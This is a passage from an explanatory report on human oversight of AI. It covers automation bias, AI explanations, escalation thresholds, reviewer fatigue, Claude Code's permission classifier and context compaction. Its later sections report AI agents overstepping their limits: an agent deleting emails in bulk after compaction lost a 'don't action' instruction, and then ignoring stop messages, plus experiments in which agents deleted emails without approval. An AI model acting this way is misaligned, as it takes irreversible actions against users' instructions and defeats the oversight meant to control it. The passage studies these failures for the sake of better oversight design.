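Training seems an obvious defence, since a doctor who knows that language models make things up should be harder to mislead. From June to August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they wished, diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on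 three cases.

Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% when blinded graders scored their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given altered advice. The difference was 14 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages appear to cover all six cases, but both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the two groups scored about the same on those three, the gap on the other three was roughly twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger still.

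Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show that it was useless. The physicians who got altered advice did worse than colleagues who got good advice on every case, but part of that gap arose because they received less help. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether they did worse than they would have with only their reference books.

In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to make physicians more selective. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians trained in AI who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw two cues. One gave ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark. The other used a number and a coloured traffic light to rate the advice on each case, based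 on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers call this a behavioural nudge, but the traffic light also gives the physician a second opinion. If the light was usually right, physicians could have improved just by deferring to it. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show how much the general accuracy figure contributed. Deliberate errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make it too, and the physician then sees a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a gain that would hardly matter in practice. Still, the intervention is one of the few remedies here that give reviewers new evidence.

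### Do explanations help?

Having the AI explain its answers may not help reviewers spot bad reasoning, though many designers hope it will. A language model can write a fluent reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and the reasons it gives may not match the process that produced the answer.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers follow an AI's recommendation more often when it comes with written reasons. In the study, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 real applications to a competition for health projects should go forward. They made some decisions without AI help, some with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with the recommendation and a written rationale. On criteria that screeners could settle with facts, the rationale made no significant difference to how often they followed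 the AI. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts reacted in much the same way.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study, analysed 3,002 decisions. It found that screeners followed the AI more often when it gave rationales, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which rationales made screeners less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. These screeners rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. "Wrong" here means that the screener and the AI disagreed with the experts, who could themselves be mistaken about promising but unusual ideas.

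The best evidence that explanations help reviewers comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

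Step-by-step explanations from an AI model hardly changed how often radiologists caught its wrong diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with a step-by-step explanation and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time without one. The difference was clearer when the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained a mistake. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of those diagnoses with the step-by-step explanation and 81.2% with a short one. A radiologist who was checking the reasoning closely should have become more hesitant after finding a mistake. The explanations seem to have worked mostly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, which is useful but doesn't protect against wrong ones. The model's step-by-step diagnoses were also right more often, at 80% against 75%. Step-by-step explanations still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this. The advantage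 disappeared when they kept only cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, but that also removed the cases where the format had most room to matter.

The third format, which listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, did worst on errors. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer 63% to 80% of the time. The format resembles how doctors reason and ought to encourage them to consider alternatives, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a doctor may not consider a sixth.

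The harm a bad explanation can do probably depends on the reviewer's expertise. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an experiment in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone. Physicians were much harder to mislead, and explanations did not significantly change their accuracy but did bring their confidence more into line with whether they were right. The lay participants also found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, according to MIT IMES's summary, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. A vague explanation contains little that a lay person could recognize as false.

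How easily the reviewer can check the explanation may matter most. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece, that explanations reduce over-reliance only if using them is easier than doing the task unaided and the person has a reason to make the effort. This would fit the competition screeners, who deferred more to rationales on matters of opinion than on matters of fact. At the refund desk, "the policy allows refunds within 60 days" is a useful explanation if it comes with a link to the clause, because the clerk can open it and see that it belongs to last year's policy. An explanation like "the customer's account appears credible" is less useful because it gives no source for the clerk to check.

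### Judging before seeing the answer

The other remedy is cognitive forcing, which means designing the interface so that people have to think before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by recording their own judgment first. A radiologist who writes down "suspicious" before seeing the AI's "benign" can't have anchored on it, and the disagreement is a reason to look again.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs for reducing over-reliance on AI with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which is a problem for companies that want staff to keep using the system.

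Cognitive forcing did not help in a later experiment, from 2026, with heart-sound recordings. Research on diagnostic software that Spitzer and colleagues cite may explain why. Suggestions significantly improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a first hypothesis, but hardly improved it when they came afterwards. People can anchor on their own answer too. In a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested, without testing it, that some physicians had stuck to their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions.

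Cognitive forcing can therefore protect reviewers from wrong advice but also lead them to reject good advice. Suppose it raises the refund clerk's catch rate from 50% to 70%, stopping 4 more of the 20 wrong proposals each day. If it also makes the clerk wrongly refuse an extra 1% of the 980 correct proposals, it adds about 10 mistakes a day. The shop is then worse off unless a wrong payment costs at least two and a half times as much as a wrong refusal. Cognitive forcing is more useful when the AI is wrong more often or its errors do serious harm, which may be why some researchers still favour it in medicine. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the skin experiment's researchers suggest having users commit to a first hypothesis before they see the AI's output.

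What the reviewer has to commit to also matters. Most of the programmers needed a test that could expose the defect, so forming an opinion first wouldn't have helped them. Writing down in advance what the function should return for two classes that share a boundary might have helped, because running the code would then have shown a mismatch. Someone still has to think of testing the boundary, and advanced programmers are probably more likely to do so than beginners.

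The refund clerk doesn't have time to judge every case independently. A clerk who has to decide every refund before seeing the assistant's proposal is still doing the whole old job, at 29 seconds a case, so the assistant saves the shop no work. If the shop wants the clerk to judge independently, it has to send the clerk fewer cases.

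## Over-automation and the reviewer's limited capacity

If the clerk reviews fewer refunds, more go out unchecked. A shop has over-automated when it lets more cases take effect without effective human review than the assistant's reliability justifies. This can happen because the shop sends the clerk too few refunds, or because it sends all of them and the clerk no longer has the attention to examine them.

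### Choosing which cases to escalate

Under an escalation rule, software usually gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold proceed, and the rest wait for a person. The rule can let a dangerous action through (a missed danger) or send a harmless one to a person (a false alarm). A missed danger usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts illustrative costs on these mistakes for coding agents:

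| What the action really is | Cost of letting it run | Cost of sending it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

An action that "needs approval" might be throwing away code that exists nowhere else, which is fine if the user agrees.

Suppose an action is either safe or should be blocked, and p is the chance that it should be blocked. Letting it run carries an average penalty of 50p, and escalating it to a person carries a penalty of 1 either way, so escalating is better when p is above 1/50, or 2%. If the action is instead either safe or in need of approval, and p is the chance that it needs approval, the average penalty is 5p for letting it run and 1 − p for escalating, so the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. A single threshold for every kind of action will therefore be wrong for some of them.

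The refund shop can do the same calculation in dollars. Suppose a proper review takes five minutes and costs $2 in wages, 2% of proposals are wrong, and a wrong refund loses the whole amount. Reviewing a refund of A dollars then saves 0.02 × h × A on average, where h is the clerk's catch rate. Review pays for itself above $100 if the clerk catches every error, above $125 if the clerk catches 80%, and above $200 if the clerk catches half. The shop therefore needs to know h to set a sensible threshold for review.

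The score also has to rank dangerous actions above safe ones. Turan scored 125 deliberately difficult actions, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a small language model for the rest. Turan then tried different thresholds for escalating actions, and catching every dangerous action meant escalating practically every safe one too. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything, though Turan notes that this depends on penalizing the worst miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

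It isn't clear which actions count as safe. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. The model called 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one. Human reviewers might disagree less or more than this, but a company still has to decide whose caution the threshold should reflect.

### Why reviewing everything can let more through

The cost table doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. It assigns a cost of at most 1 to sending an action to a person, as if reviewers always made the right decision. If reviewers did, escalating every action would waste time but never let a dangerous one through.

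Turan then drops that assumption and gives the reviewer a limited capacity, C. At the nth review, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every problem in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a problem by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th review and stays there.

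Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and every tenth one is dangerous. If the rule escalates all 100, the reviewer catches the dangerous actions at reviews 10 and 20 but has a 10% chance of missing the one at review 30. That chance rises to 30%, 50% and 70% at reviews 40, 50 and 60, and to 80% for each of the last four dangerous actions. On average, 4.8 of the 10 dangerous actions get through.

Now suppose the rule escalates only 30 actions, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. The tenth runs without review. The reviewer is still fresh for most of the nine and misses about 0.1 dangerous actions on average, so about 1.1 get through in total.

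The improvement depends on how well the score identifies dangerous actions. If the rule picked its 30 actions at random, it would include 3 dangerous ones on average and about 7 would get through, which is worse than reviewing everything. In this example, the 30 have to include at least 6 of the 10 dangerous actions for selective review to do better. The result also assumes a single reviewer. Four people reviewing 25 actions each would catch all 10, so a company that can afford more reviewers doesn't have to choose between the two policies.

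Turan found the same pattern in the 125 scored actions. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action went to the reviewer. With a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39%. The percentages themselves mean little outside this sample, because two-thirds of its actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work.

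Turan assumed the fatigue curve without measuring it on people, and presents the result as a reason to run a human study. People do get worse at long, repetitive checking, but the shape of the decline matters because a reviewer who recovers after a break could handle more than the formula allows. The formula also ignores how common errors are among the cases reviewed. In the example, 10% of the cases are dangerous when the reviewer sees all of them and 30% when the rule selects them. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, which would favour selective review even if nobody tired.

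A bigger problem is that Turan assumes a fresh reviewer is perfect. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is less than Turan's reviewer catches even when exhausted. If a reviewer caught 17% of dangers in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, reviewing all 100 actions would let 8.9 dangers through, while the selective rule would let 8.5 through. Sending a reviewer fewer cases helps a lot only if the reviewer examines the ones that remain.

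### How automation widens without a decision

The share of actions that a person reviews often falls without anyone choosing a new threshold. A Claude Code user who is tired of a prompt can write an allow-rule, which lets a kind of command run without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

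Most of these rules seem to be very broad. Anthropic finds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. A user may only want the agent to run a test script without asking, but the rule also lets it run a Python program that deletes files or sends data to a server.

An allow-rule can help if it covers only harmless commands, because it saves the user's attention for the rest, as selective escalation should. A rule that allows everything run in Python doesn't sort commands by danger, so it works more like the random selection that let 7 of 10 dangers through.

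The refund shop could drift the same way. Before a busy weekend, the manager raises the limit for automatic refunds from $100 to $150, and nobody lowers it afterwards. A month later, the manager raises it to $200 to deal with another backlog. Each increase is small and has a reason, and it looks safe afterwards because overpaid customers seldom complain.

### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic responded by adding auto mode to Claude Code, with a classifier that blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Existing allow-rules still apply before the classifier checks a command, but auto mode suspends the very broad ones. Those take effect again when the user switches modes, so someone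 who returns to manual approval for delicate work may find that many commands still run without a prompt.

Since the classifier doesn't tire, it can check every action and leave a few difficult ones for the person. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is good evidence that the classifier works better than reflexive clicking, but the company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence.

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that allowed it to use their data. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 was something like deleting rows from a live database. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level that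 Anthropic tested.

Some users chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic recommends manual checking for high-stakes changes too. Sessions that touch live systems can do damage that other sessions can't, such as deleting rows from a live database. If dangerous work were 2.6 times as common among the flagged manual sessions as among the flagged auto mode ones, that difference alone could produce the whole gap between the modes, even if both were equally safe.

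The users also differed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the mode was a research preview from March and became available to everyone only on July 10. Those who used it in May and June were early adopters, and some had other protection. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings, and Gusto limits what its agents can reach. If those measures prevented harm, auto mode would get the credit.

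The flagging can also distort the comparison, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose serious harm occurs in 20 of every 10,000 sessions in either mode. If the safety systems flag all 20, plus 300 harmless sessions in manual mode and 810 in auto mode, the harmful share is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Harmless auto mode sessions might be flagged more often if, for example, a blocked command makes a flag more likely.

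Some of the bias may instead be against auto mode. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, they have more chances to do harm, and a comparison per action would favour auto mode more strongly. It's also unclear how many of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions a person approved, since an allow-rule could have let some run without a prompt.

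Assigning the mode at random would remove most of these problems. Anthropic could also compare the same accounts before and after auto mode became the default on August 14, counting harm in all sessions, not only flagged ones. For now, auto mode is probably safer for people who approve commands by reflex, but the flagged sessions are weak evidence about people who read every command.

The customers in Vorwerck's article supplement the classifier's risk judgment by escalating certain types of action to a person. An engineer at Nuro reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has stopped auto mode from approving emails and Slack messages. Escalating by type of action is easy to understand, doesn't depend on a score being right, and keeps the number of cases small enough for a person to read.

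### Removing people too early

A company can also over-automate by removing the people who handle whatever the AI can't. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. According to ITPro, the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports a different account from staff, who said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant".

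Even the bank's own figure doesn't seem to justify cutting 45 jobs. A fall of 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls per working day for each job, which wouldn't fill a full-time post unless each call took most of an hour. The bank may have had other reasons for cutting that many jobs, but it should have checked that the fall would last before it dismissed anyone. According to the union, management admitted it hadn't properly considered that calls would keep rising for months.

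Neither side published the bot's error rate, so the case doesn't show that the bot gave wrong answers. The bank also didn't give up on automation. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports a round of about 300 job cuts followed by another 120, with automation directly affecting six positions.

Amazon lacked a check rather than staff. In December 2025, an outage hit a tool that its cloud customers use to track their spending. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem "without intervention". Amazon denies that AI was to blame and attributes the outage to user error in setting access permissions. It also points out that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions. But Amazon then began requiring peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that no second person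 previously had to approve an engineer's changes, whether or not the engineer used an agent.

The evidence on Amazon's later outages is more disputed. Its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites press reports that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, until someone deleted the reference. In another document, a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon says only one incident involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and it introduced no new approval requirements. Roytburg also mentions that Amazon had cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs since October, but offers no evidence that the cuts caused the outages.

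### What happens to the reviewer's skill

The Commonwealth Bank could offer its staff their jobs back within weeks, but skills may be harder to restore if people have stopped practising them. The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval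 1.6 to 10.5).

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was no higher than their unassisted rate before the AI was introduced, and if anything was slightly lower. Someone who compared only the days with and without the AI after its introduction would miss this and conclude that the AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%.

The fall may have causes other than lost skill. The centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, which would be a problem of capacity. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients also differed between the two periods, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per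 examination hardly changed, so the growths that doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of nearly 28 years. The doctors may have got used to the software doing part of the looking. If so, they should recover once it's gone, and a second study suggests they do. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after losing it. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but after adjustment they were neither better nor worse once it was gone.

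Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was temporary, but their study can't rule out a modest lasting loss, especially among the less experienced doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the final phase. Those doctors also had more than a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a decline. Neither study measured how often doctors found growths the AI had missed, though that is the skill a reviewer most needs. The evidence so far suggests that people may look less carefully when they are used to AI help, but it doesn't show that they permanently lose the ability.

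### Designing the agent around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skill to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that companies may use careless approvals to train the next model. If tired reviewers accept plans because they read smoothly, training could reward smooth plans over sound ones. The researchers present this loop as a risk and don't have a measured case of it.

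They conclude that developers should treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. The agent should finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together, so that the person can judge them in context. Software should check whatever doesn't need judgment, and the agent should ask for approval only where a person's judgment is likely to matter. Employers can rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, assign approval to people who don't benefit when the output goes through, and drop productivity targets that penalize careful reading.

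Critics could reply that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The Norwegian results give them some support, since those doctors showed no clear lasting harm, though supervising an agent is a new job, unlike looking for polyps without AI. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise a chain of actions while it's still running. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

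The researchers list more than a dozen measures, but few have been tested with people supervising agents. Many also use up the attention they are meant to protect. A prompt such as "What evidence would change your mind?" may help on a reviewer's fifth case of the day, but by the three-hundredth the reviewer may just click through it. Such measures therefore only make sense with a rule that keeps the number of cases low.

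The refund shop would start from the clerk's time. At five minutes a case, one clerk can review at most 96 refunds in an eight-hour shift, and fewer if the shop allows for breaks or has the clerk decide some refunds unaided to stay in practice. If more refunds than that are worth reviewing, the shop has to hire another clerk or accept the extra losses from those left unreviewed.

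## Out-of-date and wrongly retrieved information

When a shop has more refunds to review than its clerks can handle, the rest often wait in a queue. The facts can change while they wait, even though waiting looks safer than paying unchecked. A clerk may then carefully check a proposal against out-of-date information on the screen, find that everything matches, and approve a wrong payment.

Context is stale if it was once correct but no longer matches the world when the decision takes effect. This could happen at the refund desk in four ways. The assistant may read old data, such as an order record that nobody updated after a refund by phone. The clerk's screen may still show the record as it stood when the assistant made its proposal. The facts may change after the clerk clicks "approve" but before the payment tool runs. Or the system may summarise a long session to fit the model's memory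 and drop an instruction that still applies, such as "don't pay anyone until I've checked".

A fix for one of these problems often does nothing for another. Reloading the clerk's screen corrects an out-of-date display, but if nobody updated the database, the same wrong record will appear again. Reloading also can't show a change that happens ten minutes after the click.

### How fast an approval goes out of date

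Suppose an order record has a 0.5% chance of changing in any given hour. If changes come at a steady rate, the chance that a record has changed within t hours is

chance of a change = 1 − exp(−0.005t)

For a 48-hour approval queue this is 1 − exp(−0.24), so about 21% of approvals would rest on a record that had changed since the assistant read it. Time spent waiting before and after the clerk's click counts equally, unless the screen reloads the record when the clerk opens the case. Then only the time after the reload counts.

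Most changes are harmless, such as a customer correcting a phone number. Suppose one change in ten makes the refund wrong, for example because a colleague has already paid it. Over 48 hours, 1 − exp(−0.024), or about 2.4%, of refunds would become wrong. Of the 980 refunds a day that were correct when the assistant proposed them, about 23 would be wrong by the time the money went out. That is more than the 20 the assistant gets wrong. The clerk stops 16 of those 20 but can't catch the 23 that became wrong later, even by reading carefully, because the screen is out of date.

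The steady rate is a simplification that probably understates the risk of out-of-date information. Records tend to change just when a refund is waiting, because a customer who wrote on Monday about a broken kettle is quite likely to phone on Tuesday.

One remedy is to let approvals expire. At the same rate of change, only 2% of records change within four hours, so a four-hour limit between reading the record and paying would remove most of the problem. But every expired case goes back to the clerk, so if the queue is long because the clerk has too much to do, expiry makes it longer.

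The system can instead check whether the order record has changed. It stores the record's version number when the assistant reads the record, and the payment tool reads the number again immediately before paying. If the number has changed, the tool stops the payment and returns the case to the clerk. After a 48-hour wait, this check sends back about 21% of cases, whereas the four-hour limit would send back all of them. If the tool compares only the fields that matter, such as the amount, the payee and any earlier refund, it sends back about 2.4%. If one second passes between the check and the payment, the chance that the record changes is about 1.4 in a million. Programmers call this gap the "time of check to time of use" problem, and can close it completely by locking the record until the payment has gone through.

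Timestamps are the easiest remedy to add and probably the least effective. "Last updated three days ago" helps only if the clerk notices it and knows whether three days is too long for that kind of record, and by the hundredth case the clerk may have stopped noticing. A timestamp can also mislead, because it usually shows when someone last edited or copied a record, not when someone last confirmed that it was true. A file that a colleague copied this morning can look current even if it has been wrong for months. A record with an old timestamp may still be correct, such as the address of a customer who hasn't moved in ten years.

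The fresh check only detects changes in the records it reads. If the phone team logs its refunds separately, a refund doesn't change the order record's version number, so the check still passes.

### A warning in another database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

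The site had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a Bloomberg report in which officials said some staff relied on Palantir's AI-enabled Maven Smart System to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denies that its software was to blame and says it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the account of what went wrong still rests largely on unnamed officials.

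If the officials are right, the staff expected the software to check how old the intelligence was, but its maker didn't consider that part of the software's function. A reviewer could not have found the mistake from the targeting database alone, but might have found it by checking recent satellite images, which by 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. However, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to check such images.

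### An instruction that disappeared

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent on a long task eventually fills it. The software around the agent then performs compaction, which means it has a model summarise the session so far, discards the original messages and continues from the summary.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described losing an instruction this way. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts quoted by Willison (2026), Yue explains that this had worked well on a small "toy" inbox. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it had worked there for weeks. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary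 left out the instruction. The agent started deleting old emails in bulk. Yue sent several messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Yue's instruction kept a person in the loop. Once it was lost, the review share, q, fell from 1 to 0, though nobody had changed a setting. Vinay (2025) points out in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, a taxonomy of faults in deployed systems, that losing context produces no failure signal, because the missing text doesn't exist for the model.

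The explanation is Yue's, and one incident can't confirm it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore re-created the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox to review and told it not to act until the user said so. When the session passed 100,000 tokens (very roughly 75,000 words), the software compacted it, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

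The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). The before-and-after comparison may overstate the effect of compaction, since an agent could wrongly treat "continue" as permission. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, gives a cleaner comparison. It reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

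The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions with the instruction in front of it. In one session that the researchers describe, it may have done so because the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports a similar error in a different task. A user asked an agent to reply to a friend with film titles "as per their request". The summary recorded the next step as sending the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. After compaction, an agent can't tell a plan that the summariser made up from something the user said. Most of the 29 summarising prompts that the researchers collected from widely used agents include a request for decisions and next steps, which encourages the summariser to make up such plans.

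### Which instructions get lost

Across a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that the summarising methods kept only 17% of such rules on average. Two of the methods didn't use a language model to write a summary, and they kept practically none of the rules. GPT-5.4-mini kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the kind of session. It did worst on long chats that the researchers had made by joining many unrelated conversations, where a summariser might treat a rule from the start as no longer relevant. But even among 126 rules that occurred naturally in programmers' requests, no method kept more than 28.6%.

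Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on longer tasks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't base the new program on the old one. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The losses grew because each summary builds on the previous one and nothing restores a dropped rule. This happened even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed a lot, with Claude Opus 4.6 losing 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex losing 2.73.

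Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary of the conversation lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They argue that an agent can reread its half-finished code to find out what it is building, whereas an instruction like "don't touch the payments folder" exists only in the conversation. Summaries also tend to keep what the agent needs to continue working, and it can continue without a prohibition. This is especially bad for human review, because "ask me first" is also a prohibition and so is more likely to be lost.

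These percentages are approximate. The overall loss was 19% when one language model judged whether each instruction had survived, and 24.5% when a model from a different family did. The program-building experiment also doesn't show that lost rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had begun before the first summary. Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment is better evidence of how lost rules affect behaviour, though it used a weaker model.

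The most direct remedy is to store standing rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts the rules from the conversation and attaches them to each new summary. It preserved more than 90% of the rules, and a model given the resulting summaries chose the compliant answer to a multiple-choice question at least 93% of the time. The 13 sessions with unapproved deletions suggest that behaving well through a long task is harder than choosing the right answer. For actions that are hard to undo, it's safer not to rely on the model's memory. If the email software blocks every deletion until the user confirms it, the user's approval is required even if the summary leaves out the rule.

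### How retrieval works and where it goes wrong

The model may never receive the document it needs, even when every record is current and every instruction is intact. Most assistants can't read all of an organisation's files for each case, so they search for a few. The shop assistant's search in the broken kettle case helps show where this can fail.

Long before the customer writes, software splits the shop's policies, notes and records into passages and indexes them. Many systems index a passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the request arrives, the system turns it into a query, perhaps "refund, kettle, damaged in transit". It compares the query with the index, ranks the passages by similarity and puts the top few, say five, into the model's context. The model then writes its answer, often with a citation for each claim.

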